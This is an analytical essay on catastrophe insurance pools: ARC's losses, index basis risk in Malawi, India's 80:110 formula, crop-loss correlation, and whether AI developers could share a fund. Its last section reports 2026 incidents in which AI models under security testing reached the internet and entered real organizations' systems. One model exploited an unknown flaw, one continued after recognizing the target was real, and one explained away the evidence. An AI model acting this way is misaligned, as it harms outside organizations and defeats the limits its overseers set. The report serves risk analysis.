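The first three rows come from ARC Ltd.'s accounts. The accumulated loss for 2021 includes $4.4 million from a change in accounting rules. The 2024 loss comes from *Fitch downgrades ARC’s ratings on sustained earnings volatility* (Wells, 2026), and the 2025 profit comes from *ARC Ltd. posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m* (Jain, 2026). The accumulated losses for 2024 and 2025 are running totals based on the 2023 balance and those results.

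ARC's 2022 accounts show where the money for a bad year came from. ARC earned $22.8 million in premiums and spent $11.3 million of that on reinsurance, leaving $11.5 million. Its insurance costs, mainly claims, were $37.8 million. The remaining premiums covered $11.5 million of this and reinsurers paid $8.0 million. The other $18.3 million, almost half, had to come out of ARC's capital. Running costs and investment losses made the final result worse.

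In 2023, premium income doubled, claims fell, and ARC recovered about half of what it had lost in 2022. In 2024 it had its largest loss of the five years, with claims and expenses at 180 percent of premiums on the measure that Wells reports.

At the end of 2023 ARC owed its lenders $86.6 million and had $62.5 million to repay them with after covering its other debts. The debt had shrunk from $98.3 million only because the pound had fallen against the dollar. Adding the later results at the same exchange rate leaves ARC with about $38 million at the end of 2025. To repay everything by 2034, it would need to make about $6 million a year on average, but from 2021 to 2025 it lost an average of $8.5 million a year.

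ARC could still survive. Its premiums rose 26 percent in 2025, to $48.6 million, and its operating costs fell 37 percent. But even its 2025 profit is only limited reassurance. Jain reports a net loss ratio of 92 percent and an expense ratio of 12 percent. If both ratios use the same measure of premiums, net claims and expenses came to 104 percent of premiums, so ARC lost a little on insurance and made its profit elsewhere, perhaps on investments or currency movements.

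Fitch, a credit rating agency, lowered ARC's rating as an insurer from A- to BBB+ in March 2026. It put ARC's own credit quality at bb+, just below investment grade, and added three notches because it expects Germany and Britain to support the company. It also expects them to provide more capital. According to Wells, the same two sponsors oversee ARC's governance and subsidize countries' premiums. ARC can still plausibly promise to pay claims, but much of that promise now depends on the sponsors' continued support.

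So ARC has solved the problem of an early drought but not the problem of repayment. It had a bad year in 2022 and a worse one in 2024, with only one year in between to recover, while the pool in the ledger had nine good years.

### The southern African drought of 2023–24

Much of the 2024 loss can be traced to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that tends to bring hot, dry weather to southern Africa. It ruined harvests across the region. Insurance Journal (2024) reported in April that Zimbabwe expected to harvest about 60 percent less corn than in 2023. Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe had all declared a national disaster.

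Zimbabwe's government received $16.8 million. Payments to aid agencies brought the country's total to about $32 million, according to ReliefWeb's *The ARC Group makes a total of $32 million USD climate insurance*. Zambia's government received $9.98 million and the World Food Programme another $3.33 million for work there, according to African Risk Capacity (ARC, 2024). Malawi received $11.2 million. ARC expected to pay $62 million across the region by September 2024, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*.

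That is more than the $56.1 million in premiums that ARC wrote across the whole continent in 2023, and some of those premiums were for policies lasting several years. Spreading risk over many African countries helps when drought hits the Sahel one year and Zimbabwe the next, but much less when a single El Niño dries out several neighboring countries that all hold policies.

Although the payouts were large for ARC, they were small for the countries. Zambia's came to about $2.80 for each of the 3.6 million people ARC's model counted as affected. The government planned to spend the money on 92,515 households over six months. If all of it reached them, each would have received about $108, or $18 a month. That could make a real difference to a family without a harvest, but most affected families would have received nothing.

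Timing is probably the better argument for this kind of insurance. By mid-June 2024, Zambia had its money and had agreed with ARC on how to spend it. A government that relies on appeals to donors doesn't know how much it will get or when.

Switzerland, KfW and a fund run with the African Development Bank helped pay the premiums for both Zambia and Zimbabwe. Donors therefore contributed to both the premiums and the capital that covered the shortfall. Later payouts were smaller. Malawi received $3.38 million for drought in the 2024–25 season, and Mozambique received $5.4 million for drought and a tropical cyclone, according to African Risk Capacity (2025). Across all its business, ARC paid $21.4 million in claims in 2025.

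### The drought that the model missed

ARC can pay quickly because it doesn't inspect fields. It sells index insurance, which pays according to a measurement such as rainfall instead of the policyholder's actual loss. ARC's software, Africa RiskView, uses satellite data to estimate whether crops got enough water and then how many people a drought has affected. If the result passes a level set in the policy, the country receives a payout. ARC and each government adjust the model beforehand to fit the country's crops and drought history, as Middle East Insurance Review explains.

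The index can fail to match real losses, a problem insurers call basis risk, and Malawi had a severe case. The government paid a $4.7 million premium for the 2015–16 season. Drought followed, and in April 2016 the government declared a national emergency. A month later the World Food Programme estimated that 6.5 million Malawians were going hungry. ARC's model put the number of people affected at 20,594, too few for any payout, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*.

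The government asked for a review, and ARC's staff found that they had set up the model for maize varieties that take 120 to 140 days to grow, although many farmers had switched to one that takes 90 days. ARC explains that the season's rainfall was particularly bad for the faster-growing crop. Correcting the growing period raised the model's count to about 2 million people, and ARC agreed to pay $8.1 million.

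Malawi got the money in January 2017, nine months after declaring an emergency. The payout covered about 2 percent of the $395 million the authorities thought they needed. ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* calls the policy an experiment that failed Malawi and blames major defects in the model, the data and the process for deciding on a payout. African Risk Capacity replied that the charge of failure was "simply untrue" and that ActionAid had drawn general conclusions from one season in one country.

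ActionAid has the stronger case about Malawi. An emergency payment that arrives nine months late has missed much of its purpose, even if it is nearly twice the premium. ARC is right that one bad season doesn't prove that index insurance can't work, but the problem went beyond a single wrong setting. e-Pact, which evaluated ARC for the British government, questioned whether the water index and satellite data validly measured a drought's impact. It also found that countries were signing policies before they had spent enough time adapting the model. In its three case studies, the model improved a great deal over two or three years of adjustment.

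GFDRR, a disaster-risk program at the World Bank, tried a way to find such weaknesses in advance (GFDRR 2017). It varied the model's inputs, one or several at a time, for maize in Malawi, millet in Niger and pasture in Mauritania to see how much the results changed. A test like this can show that the payout depends heavily on the growing period of maize, but someone still has to find out what farmers are planting.

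Under the model's original settings, ARC owed Malawi nothing. It paid because it agreed after the drought to correct the model and revise the policy. That was probably the right decision, since few governments would keep buying insurance that didn't pay out after an obvious disaster. But if a pool corrects its index only when a member has gone without a payout, it will make up underpayments without ever recovering overpayments. Its premiums would have to cover the difference, or its reserve would run down faster than the model predicts.

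### India's 80:110 arrangement

India's national crop insurance scheme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, caps the farmer's share of the premium at 2 percent of the insured amount for food and oilseed crops in the monsoon season, 1.5 percent in the winter season, and 5 percent for commercial and horticultural crops. The central and state governments pay the rest to an insurance company.

When losses are low, the company can make a large profit from what is mostly public money. When losses are very high, it may not want to come back the next year. The 80:110 arrangement, which the Beed district of Maharashtra adopted in 2020, limits both outcomes. The name refers to claims as percentages of total premiums. Below 80 percent, the company returns part of the surplus to the state. Above 110 percent, the state pays the excess:

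refund to the state = 80% of premiums − claims, if claims are below 80%

state's extra payment = claims − 110% of premiums, if claims are above 110%

Suppose premiums are 100. In a good year with claims of 50, the company keeps 20 of the 50 surplus and returns 30. In a drought year with claims of 160, it pays out the 100 in premiums and another 10 of its own, and the state pays the other 50. When claims are between 80 and 110, the company keeps any gain and bears any loss.

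| Claims | Company's gain or loss | Refund to the state | Extra payment by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +20 | 30 | 0 |
| 95 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | −10 | 0 | 50 |

After one good year and one drought year like these, the company would be 10 ahead, before its running costs, and the state would be 20 behind. Their combined loss of 10 is the amount by which claims exceeded premiums over the two years.

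The company can gain up to 20 but lose only 10. If every year were either very good or very bad, it would break even with two bad years for each good one. The state therefore can't expect its refunds to cover its extra payments just because premiums match claims over time. The company's gain isn't all profit, though, because it also has to pay for running the business and for the capital at risk.

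The pool in the ten-year ledger, whose premiums do match its claims, is an example. Under the 80:110 formula, the state would receive no refund in the nine ordinary years, because claims never fall below 80, and would pay 170 in the drought, when claims reach 280. The company would gain 180 in the ordinary years and lose 10 in the drought, finishing 170 ahead before costs.

Lower claims in ordinary years wouldn't help the state if drought claims were correspondingly higher. If claims were 60 in each of nine years and 460 in the drought year, the state would receive 180 in refunds and pay out 350, again leaving it 170 short. The state would break even over such a decade only if claims totaled no more than 830 on premiums of 1,000.

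Farmers pay far less than this cover costs, and the formula doesn't require them to make up the difference. The state pays the excess as soon as claims pass 110 percent, so an early drought leaves neither the farmers nor the company with a debt to repay. However, the refunds belong to the state, and the formula doesn't require it to save them. A state that saves 30 after a good harvest has a reserve for the next drought, but if it spends that money on roads, it will have to find the money for the drought elsewhere.

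## When saving across years can replace spreading across members

Saskatchewan's crop insurer covers most of the province's seeded land, but that was little help in 2021, because drought damaged so much of it at once. The insurer paid the claims with money from earlier years. A pool can steady its losses by adding members or by adding years, and adding years can sometimes help when many members have losses at the same time.

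### Why more members stop helping

A pool has n members of equal size. Each member's yearly loss has a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far the loss tends to stray from its average, and a variance of σ². The correlation ρ between two members' losses is 0 if they don't tend to move together and 1 if they always do. For a loss that either happens or doesn't, correlation shows how much one member's loss raises another's chance of loss. If each farm has a 10 percent chance of losing its crop and the correlation is 0.2, then once one farm has lost its crop, the chance for any other farm rises to 28 percent.

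To get the variance of the pool's total loss, add up the n members' variances, then add ρσ² for each member paired with each of the n − 1 others. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per member:

variance of the average loss = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second part shrinks toward zero as members join. The first part, ρσ², stays the same however large the pool becomes.

| Pool | Correlation | Standard deviation of the average loss | Independent members that would do as well |
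|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 farms | 0 | 0.03σ | 1,000 |
| 1,000 farms | 0.2 | 0.45σ | 5 |
| 1,000,000 farms | 0.2 | 0.45σ | 5 |
| 5 developers | 0 | 0.45σ | 5 |
| 5 developers | 0.6 | 0.82σ | 1.5 |

A pool of a thousand farms whose losses have a correlation of 0.2 is no steadier than a pool of five AI developers whose losses are independent. Correlation removes nearly all the benefit of having so many farms, while the developers' pool is limited by its small size. If the developers' losses are also correlated, their pool becomes even less steady. At a correlation of 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, pooling the five developers spreads risk only as well as pooling about one and a half independent companies.

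The table understates the developers' difficulty, because a rare loss varies more in proportion to its expected cost. When a loss of fixed size has a one-in-ten chance, its standard deviation is three times its expected value, and at one in fifty it is seven times. For a pool of five developers with independent one-in-fifty losses, the standard deviation is therefore 3.1 times the expected yearly loss, compared with 1.3 times for the thousand correlated farms.

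The usual rules for sizing a fund also fail with so few members. Wang and Zhang's *On the Possibility of Private Crop Insurance Market* describes a common rule, which is to hold the expected loss plus about two standard deviations so that the money runs out in only about 2.5 percent of years. This works if the pool's total loss follows a bell curve, a reasonable assumption for thousands of farms whose losses are weakly correlated. Under the same rule, the five independent developers would hold about 0.7 of a single loss, so the fund could not pay in full in the 9.6 percent of years when at least one of them had a loss.

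### How much riskier correlation made US crop insurers

The best-known measurement for crop insurance comes from Miranda and Glauber (1997), in *Systemic Risk, Reinsurance, and the Failure of Crop Insurance Markets*. Using a model of the US market, they calculated how variable the payouts of each of the ten largest crop insurers were relative to their average, first with historical correlations between yields and then with no correlation. The insurers' portfolios were twenty to fifty times riskier than they would have been with independent yields. According to Mason, Hayes and Lence (2001), in *Systemic Risk in U.S. Crop and Revenue Insurance Programs*, the exact range was 22 to 49, and the insurers did not seem to have diversified badly.

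Modest correlation between farms' losses is enough to produce those multiples. With 10,000 equal policies, a correlation of 0.05 makes a portfolio 22 times riskier than independence would, and a correlation of 0.24 makes it 49 times riskier. The multiple is so large partly because 10,000 independent policies would carry almost no risk. A comparison with other kinds of insurance is more useful. Feng and Hayes (2014), in *Is Government Involvement Really Necessary*, report Miranda and Glauber's finding that crop insurers' portfolio risk was about ten times that of conventional lines.

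Miranda and Glauber concluded that private crop insurance was "doomed to fail" without affordable reinsurance. They proposed contracts that would pay an insurer when an area's average yield fell below a set level, whatever happened on the farms it insured. In their model, these contracts absorbed most of the shared risk and brought insurers' exposure down to levels typical of property and liability insurance.

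The correlation formula helps explain why this could work. Each farm's loss has a part shared with other farms, whose variance is ρσ², and a part of its own, whose variance is (1 − ρ)σ². Pooling a thousand farms already averages out most of the second part. If the reinsurance contract paid exactly the shared part, the standard deviation of the average loss would fall from 0.45σ to 0.03σ. A real contract would reduce it less, because a state's average yield never perfectly matches the shared part of one insurer's losses.

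But whoever sells the contract now holds the shared risk. In the United States, the government takes on this risk through its reinsurance agreement with crop insurers. Mason and colleagues simulated 2,500 possible years of corn, soybean and wheat harvests, using 1997 policies and prices. They estimated the reinsurance's fair value at $78.7 million and found a 5 percent chance that the government would have to pay the insurers $1 billion or more. Total crop insurance premiums that year were $1.78 billion. They also tested whether the government could pass some of the risk to investors through futures and options on prices and yields. This reduced the risk appreciably, but they called it "clearly no panacea".

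### Did correlation kill private crop insurance?

In the late 1800s and early 1900s, several private companies tried to sell policies covering drought along with nearly every other hazard. Smith and Glauber (2012) report in *Agricultural Insurance in Developed Countries* that these companies generally could not protect themselves from large losses. Insurance against hail alone did much better. German farmers could buy it by the late 1700s, and by the late 1800s it was available in many European countries and the United States.

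Hail usually damages a narrow strip of land, while a drought can cover several states, so this history fits the correlation explanation. It also fits Smith and Glauber's explanation that hail cover succeeded because insurers can easily verify the damage. When a policy covers everything, the insurer has to work out whether dry weather or poor farming ruined the crop, and farmers who know their land is risky are the keenest to buy. We can't tell from the early failures how much each problem contributed.

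Duncan and Myers (1997), in *Crop Insurance Under Catastrophic Risk*, worked out how correlation alone could prevent a market. In their model, farmers and insurers both dislike risk, and every pair of farms has the same correlation. Each extra policy brings an insurer some expected profit, but it also adds to a risk that the insurer can't average away. However many farmers sign up, the insurer's net benefit, after a deduction for risk, can never exceed

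(λσ² − c)² ÷ (2ψρσ²),

where λ measures how much farmers dislike risk, ψ measures how much insurers do, and c is the insurer's cost per unit of cover. An insurer that can do better in another business won't sell crop insurance. Doubling the correlation halves the ceiling. With no correlation there is no ceiling, and enough farmers can always support a market. Even when a market survives, higher correlation raises the premium and leads farmers to buy less cover.

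But insurers can pass the risk on. Goodwin (2013), in *Agricultural Reinsurance Issues*, finds the case for government involvement unpersuasive given the size of the world's reinsurance industry. More than 200 companies sell reinsurance, and investors can take on similar risks through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. A drought that overwhelms an Iowa insurer may be a small loss for a company that also reinsures against Japanese earthquakes and European storms. Smith and Glauber agree that crop liabilities are small next to the global reinsurance market, even though Glauber helped make the original case that correlation was the obstacle. In their later paper, they treat reinsurance as a cost that raises premiums and see no essential market failure in it.

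They point instead to how little farmers will pay. In one Australian study they cite, more than 56 percent of farmers would not consider rainfall insurance. Very few would pay more than 110 percent of the fair premium, and almost none would pay more than 120 percent. Farmers have cheaper ways to cope with a bad harvest, such as saving, borrowing, growing several crops or working off the farm. Smith and Glauber report that governments need to cover all the administrative costs and about 40 percent of the fair premium to get even half of farmers to join.

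Goodwin's objection is convincing about how much capital exists, but it doesn't address what that capital costs. Investors want a return for holding a risk that can lose them a great deal in one year, and even a modest charge above the fair premium drives most farmers away. Correlated losses and farmers' reluctance to pay may therefore have held back drought insurance together. If farmers had been willing to pay 50 percent above the fair premium, insurers could have afforded a lot of reinsurance.

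### Whether a wider pool solves it

The correlation formula assumes that every pair of members is equally correlated, but losses on real farms are more correlated when the farms are close together. If correlation disappears with distance, the average correlation across all pairs in a very large pool can be close to zero, and the part of the risk that adding members cannot reduce becomes small.

Wang and Zhang argue that the United States is large enough for this. They studied wheat, soybean and corn yields from 1972 to 1997 in 2,000 to 2,641 counties per crop. Yields in different counties stopped being positively correlated within 570 miles, and often at much shorter distances. They estimated that the standard deviation of a nationwide pool's average loss would be only 4 to 7 percent of a single county's. They calculated that guarding against bad years would add at most $2.14 an acre to premiums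 for wheat, $2.72 for soybeans and $4.20 for corn, before administrative costs.

On these figures, correlation makes the pool two to three times riskier than it would be if losses were independent, far less than Miranda and Glauber's 22 to 49 times. Some of the gap comes from using counties instead of individual policies, because a county's average yield already reflects the correlation among its own farms. The method probably accounts for more. Wang and Zhang subtracted each year's average departure from trend across all counties before measuring that year's correlation. If every county had fallen 20 bushels short in the same year, the subtraction would have removed the entire shortfall. It also forces the average correlation across all pairs of counties slightly below zero, so if neighbors are positively correlated, some distant counties must come out negatively correlated. The study shows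 that crop failures cluster by region, but it can't show how bad a nationwide failure might be.

Losses also seem to be most correlated across members when they are largest. Feng and Hayes describe an earlier study by Goodwin of corn yields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. The correlation between counties' yields fell with distance, but much more slowly in years of extreme weather than in normal years. A pool that estimates its risk from normal years will therefore overestimate how much distant members can help in a drought.

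In *Diversifying systemic risk in agriculture*, Feng and Hayes (2016) studied a still wider pool that combined five crops in the United States and China. They used American yields from 1970 to 2013 and Chinese yields from 1979 to 2009, and their statistical model allowed losses within a country to move together more closely in bad years than in good ones. Yields were clearly correlated within each country, but almost uncorrelated between the two. Feng and Hayes conclude that combining policies across crops and countries can eliminate both the correlation and the tendency for extreme losses to occur together.

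Feng and Hayes found a low correlation between the countries, but they partly assumed the absence of joint extremes. In the 2014 version, they looked at plots of the data, saw no sign of shared disasters, and then modeled the link between the countries in ways that rule them out. The two sets of records overlap for only 31 years, which is too short to reveal much about a disaster that might strike both countries once in a century. Still, there is good physical reason to expect droughts in Iowa and Henan to be largely unrelated. An insurer that could sell in both places would be much safer than one confined to either. Feng and Hayes also cite studies that found Germany and China each too small on its own to make private weather insurance viable.

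Members can also change the correlation through their own choices. In *Unpriced Diversification in US Crop Insurance*, Klosin and Solomon (2026) consider a farm with four fields. A single policy on all four costs the insurer less than four separate policies, because a good field can make up for a bad one. The single policy's expected payouts are 81 percent of those on separate policies if the farmer plants only one variety, and 65 percent if the farmer plants half winter and half spring varieties. Current premiums don't reflect this difference, so the farmer has little reason to consider it.

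A pool of five developers can't recruit 2,000 more to spread its risk as the nationwide farm pool does. It could sell its risk to reinsurers who hold many unrelated risks, if they would take it at an acceptable price. Otherwise it has to save money in good years to pay for losses in bad ones.

### What years can do

If losses in different years are independent, averaging over T years divides the whole variance by T, including the part that members share:

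variance of the average yearly loss = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] ÷ T

A drought that hits every farm this year doesn't change the chance of drought next year, so averaging losses over years can reduce a risk that adding farms cannot. Five developers with a correlation of 0.6 would need only about three and a half years to make their average loss as steady as that of the thousand correlated farms in one year. But the correlated farms would need about 200 years, and the developers about 680, to match a single year of a thousand independent farms.

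The average yearly loss can also become steadier while the fund's balance becomes less predictable. Over ten years, the standard deviation of the average yearly loss falls to about a third of its one-year value, but the standard deviation of the total loss rises to about three times that value. A fund has to pay the total, so it may need larger savings or debts. Wang and Zhang recognized that an insurer might reduce the extra premium by saving surpluses from earlier years, but they left the question for later research.

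How long does a pool need to recover from a bad year? Suppose bad years come with probability p and the premium is fair. Then the surplus in a good year, multiplied by the chance of a good year, must equal the shortfall in a bad year multiplied by p. It follows that

good years needed to repay a bad one = (1 − p) ÷ p,

without interest. The size of the loss cancels out, because a larger loss means a proportionately larger premium and surplus. At one in ten, the pool needs nine good years, as in the ten-year ledger. At one in fifty, it needs 49.

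American crop insurance has had shortfalls in about a third of years, so it needs to save through only about two good years for each bad one. The 2012 drought left it $6.3 billion short, counting the government's share of premiums. By the same count, the next four years produced a combined surplus of $9.5 billion. Saving across years suits droughts partly because they come so often.

The size of a shortfall still matters when someone has to find the money to cover it. The 2012 shortfall was a little over half of that year's premiums. But a pool that collects one-fiftieth of the cost of a one-in-fifty-year loss each year would be short by 49 years of premiums if the loss came in its first year.

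### Filling a fund for one large loss

The catastrophe fund that a group of developers might want is close to this extreme case. It saves for one loss of size L, which has a yearly probability p, and pays nothing else. The fair premium is pL a year. Without interest, the fund is full after

L ÷ pL = 1/p years.

When p is 0.02, that is 50 years. If premiums arrive at the start of each year, the fund can pay in full only if no loss happens in the first 49. The chance of that is 0.98 to the 49th power, or about 37 percent. The chance that a loss comes before the fund can pay in full is therefore about 63 percent.

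A rarer loss doesn't improve the odds. At one in a hundred, the chance that the loss comes before the fund is full is still 63 percent, because the fund takes twice as long to fill. For any small p, this chance stays close to 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718.

Charging more does help, because it shortens the wait:

| Premium, compared with the fair premium | Years to fill the fund | Chance that the loss comes first |
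|---|---|---|
| Same | 50 | 63% |
| Twice | 25 | 38% |
| Five times | 10 | 17% |
| Ten times | 5 | 8% |

If members double the premium, there is still a chance of just under 40 percent that the fund will be too small when they need it. To bring that chance below 10 percent, they would have to pay in a sixth of the loss every year, more than eight times the fair premium. For a $10 billion loss, five equal members would each pay about $333 million a year for six years, compared with a fair premium of $40 million a year.

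These higher payments needn't be wasted. A mutual could stop collecting premiums once the fund was full, and members could agree to get their money back if they eventually closed it. The main cost is that members can't use the money elsewhere while it sits in the fund, which might be a large cost for a fast-growing company with good investment opportunities.

If the fund earned 3 percent interest a year, it would fill in 31 years at the fair premium, and the chance that the loss came first would drop to about 45 percent. But if the potential loss also grew by 3 percent a year, the gain would disappear. That could easily happen if companies and governments relied more on AI each year.

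A partly full fund is still useful, but it can't guarantee full payment. If the loss came in year 25, the fund could pay half of it, which might be enough to keep a member solvent or compensate the worst-affected victims.

### What saving across years requires

A fund can rely on saving across years only if its loss has a limit. Suppose losses come in four sizes: 100 with a one-in-ten chance each year, 1,000 with a one-in-a-hundred chance, 10,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and 100,000 with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Each size adds 10 to the fair premium, for a total of 40. If the list continued this way forever, both the possible loss and the fair premium would be unlimited.

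Half of that premium pays for the two largest sizes of loss, and there is about a 95 percent chance that neither will occur in 50 years. Members would be under constant pressure to conclude that they were paying too much. Yet even if the fund never paid a claim, it would need 2,500 years to save 100,000. Limiting every payout to 1,000 would reduce the fair premium to about 21. The fund could then save enough for the largest payout in about 47 years, again assuming it paid no claims. The cap makes the fund possible by leaving the rest of the damage to victims, the responsible company or the government.

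The odds also have to be reasonably stable. If the chance of a loss L starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every three years, a pool that knew this could charge the right premium every year, rising from 1 percent of L to 16 percent in year thirteen. Even so, it would have saved only 21 percent of L after nine years, just as the yearly chance rose to 8 percent. Over fifteen years, the chance of at least one loss would be about 63 percent. The quiet early years add little to the fund because the risk was lower and so were the premiums. In a drought pool with steady odds, members pay the same amount toward the next drought every year.

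A real pool would also have to learn how likely a loss is, and ten years without one can't show that an estimate of 2 percent a year is right. If members begin by thinking that yearly chances of 2 percent and 10 percent are equally likely, ten years without a loss should make them only about 70 percent confident in the lower figure. The fair premium would then be 4.4 percent of L, more than twice what it would be if they knew the chance was 2 percent.

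Saving across years works only if bad years don't come in long runs. Suppose the pool in the ten-year ledger still has a drought in a tenth of all years, but each drought year now has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. The fair premium is still 100. But if the first year is a drought, the pool's debt has a 50 percent chance of growing from 180 to 360 before the pool has repaid anything. Over long periods, the pool would need about 26 years to smooth its losses as much as ten years would if droughts were independent.

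Wang and Zhang note that researchers generally assume weather, and therefore yield, is independent from year to year. A drought that dries out the soil for the following season would weaken that assumption, and a cause of failure that persists until someone finds and fixes it would violate it completely. The correlation formula also applies to years in place of members. If every pair of years has a correlation of 0.2, a fund that lasts a thousand years smooths losses no more than it would over five independent years.

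Finally, a new fund needs credit or starting capital, and the rarer the loss, the cheaper the credit has to be. If the loss comes in the first year, the fund must borrow (1 − p)L, and its premium of pL has to cover at least the interest. The highest interest rate it can survive is therefore

p ÷ (1 − p).

For the one-in-ten drought, this is the 11 percent limit in the ledger. For a one-in-fifty catastrophe, it is only about 2 percent.

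Suppose five developers together insure against a loss of 1,000 that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and each pays 4 a year into a shared fund. The loss comes in year three, when the fund holds 60, and they borrow the other 940 at 3 percent. The first year's interest is 28 and their combined premiums are 20, so the debt grows even without another loss. To repay it in 20 years while still saving for the next catastrophe, each developer would have to pay about 17 a year, more than four times the original premium. If one of the five had failed in the disaster, the other four would each have to pay about 21 a year.

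## Why AI developers' losses may come together

The correlation of 0.6 between AI developers' losses, used earlier to compare developers with farms, was an invented figure. Developers have had too few large losses for anyone to calculate a real one. When losses are rare and each cause strikes either one developer or all of them, the correlation is roughly the share of each developer's risk that comes from the industry-wide causes. At 0.6, three-fifths of the risk would come from causes such as a weakness that all developers' models share or a court ruling that applies to every company.

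### Many customers or many developers

Suppose five developers each have 1,000 business customers. Every year, each customer has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss that its developer must pay for. The expected cost is $50 million a year whether or not the losses are correlated, but the chance of a disastrous year depends on which losses happen together:

| Losses that happen together | Chance of at least $1 billion in claims | Chance of $5 billion in claims |
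|---|---|---|
| None | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Those of one developer's customers | 4.9% | One in 10 billion |
| Those of every developer's customers | 1% | 1% |

When one flaw hits all of a developer's customers, an insurer covering those customers gets 1,000 claims at once. A developers' fund gets a single claim for $1 billion, but it can limit what it pays each member. A limit of $200 million would reduce the fair premium to $10 million a year, so one claim would cost 20 years of premiums. If the flaw is in every developer's models, bad years are rarer, but each brings five claims, which would cost 100 years of premiums even with the limit. The fund could also cap its total annual payout, but then members would get only part of their cover when they all needed it.

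Much of the worry about correlated AI losses concerns customers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but can't readily price a model provider's mistake that affects many policyholders. For a developers' fund, the greater risk is a cause that affects several providers.

### A flaw in one company's model

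In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues use the episode to show how one change can reach every business that relies on a model. Three providers dominate the market, so such a change can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't alter the other two providers' models.

Trout and colleagues identify two things that limit the damage. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider. Both mainly protect customers, which reduces the size of an individual developer's claim.

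An outage at one developer could also cause outages at others when customers switch to backup providers. If a large provider goes down and its customers all move to its rivals, the rivals may not have enough computing capacity, and several developers could owe compensation for outages on the same day. Trout and colleagues propose standard rerouting systems that would spread the extra demand and stop one provider's failure from causing others.

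### Weaknesses that models share

Attackers might find a way around every company's safeguards, tamper with training data that all developers use, or exploit a flaw in the software that connects most AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) to other programs. If they harmed several developers' customers before the companies could fix the problem, those developers would all owe money.

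Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that a technique discovered at one lab might carry over to similar systems elsewhere before any single lab's internal review could respond. Mehta wants developers to report such findings to a government clearinghouse that would alert other developers. Trout and colleagues say that researchers have so far only demonstrated such industry-wide attacks, and that none has persisted or caused a major loss. They credit fast patching, since developers rebuild much of their technology every few months.

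Patching a flaw quickly helps the fund less than it helps the victims. A patch that arrives after two months may prevent most of the harm, but if two developers' customers have already suffered losses, both claims still fall in the same year.

Different companies' models often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both their companies and architectures differed.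 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

These results weaken the case for relying on a rival's model as a backup, since it may make the same mistake. But the 60 percent figure isn't an estimate of the correlation between developers' losses. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, and models may agree on some wrong answers because those answers are more plausible than others. The tests also measure common errors rather than the rare ones a catastrophe fund would pay for. And the fund would bear a loss only if someone acted on the mistake, suffered harm and won compensation.

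Safeguards can also make similar models behave differently. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had much better protections. Developers' losses could therefore be much less correlated than their models' exam answers.

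### Shared suppliers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing, storage and networking that AI agents use, according to Trout and colleagues. A failure at one of them could take several developers' services offline at once. The damage could be large. Trout and colleagues put the US cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty security update, in the tens of billions of dollars.

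Several developers would owe money only if their contracts made them responsible for a supplier's failure. They might then try to recover the money from the cloud company, which could also be a member of the fund. Google, for example, sells both cloud services and AI models.

Developers also use the same companies to test their models, and one of these companies was central to several incidents in 2026. In some tests, the model's task is to break into a fictional organization's computers. The model normally has no internet access, but in several of these tests, models reached the internet and entered real organizations' systems.

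| Developer | Real systems entered | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several organizations, in four incidents | The testing company Irregular had left access open by mistake |
| Meta | One company | Same problem at Irregular |
| Google | Three companies | Same problem at Irregular |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services | The model exploited a previously unknown flaw |

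Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). It also confirmed that the same problems were behind Google's incidents (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). One person familiar with the tests told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

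Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Hugging Face case had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the same was true of another incident, in which testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access.

A simple test of whether incidents share a cause, rather than just a pattern, is whether one repair would have prevented them all. Closing the connection at Irregular would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, but not the Hugging Face breach or the British test. So three developers shared a cause, while OpenAI's case fits only the wider pattern of capable models doing harm during security tests.

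Irregular's mistake was the shared cause that gave the models access, but how much harm followed also depended on how each model behaved. Sabin reports that Google's model stopped when it recognized that it had reached real companies. Anthropic found in its September 2026 alignment assessment that one of its models had continued after recognizing that its target was real, and that another had repeatedly explained away the evidence.

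A fund that paid claims in the year members reported them could also receive several at once because one company's announcement made the others check their records, even if the accidents were unrelated. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January and Google's in May, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own on July 21. Irregular notified the other labs later that month.

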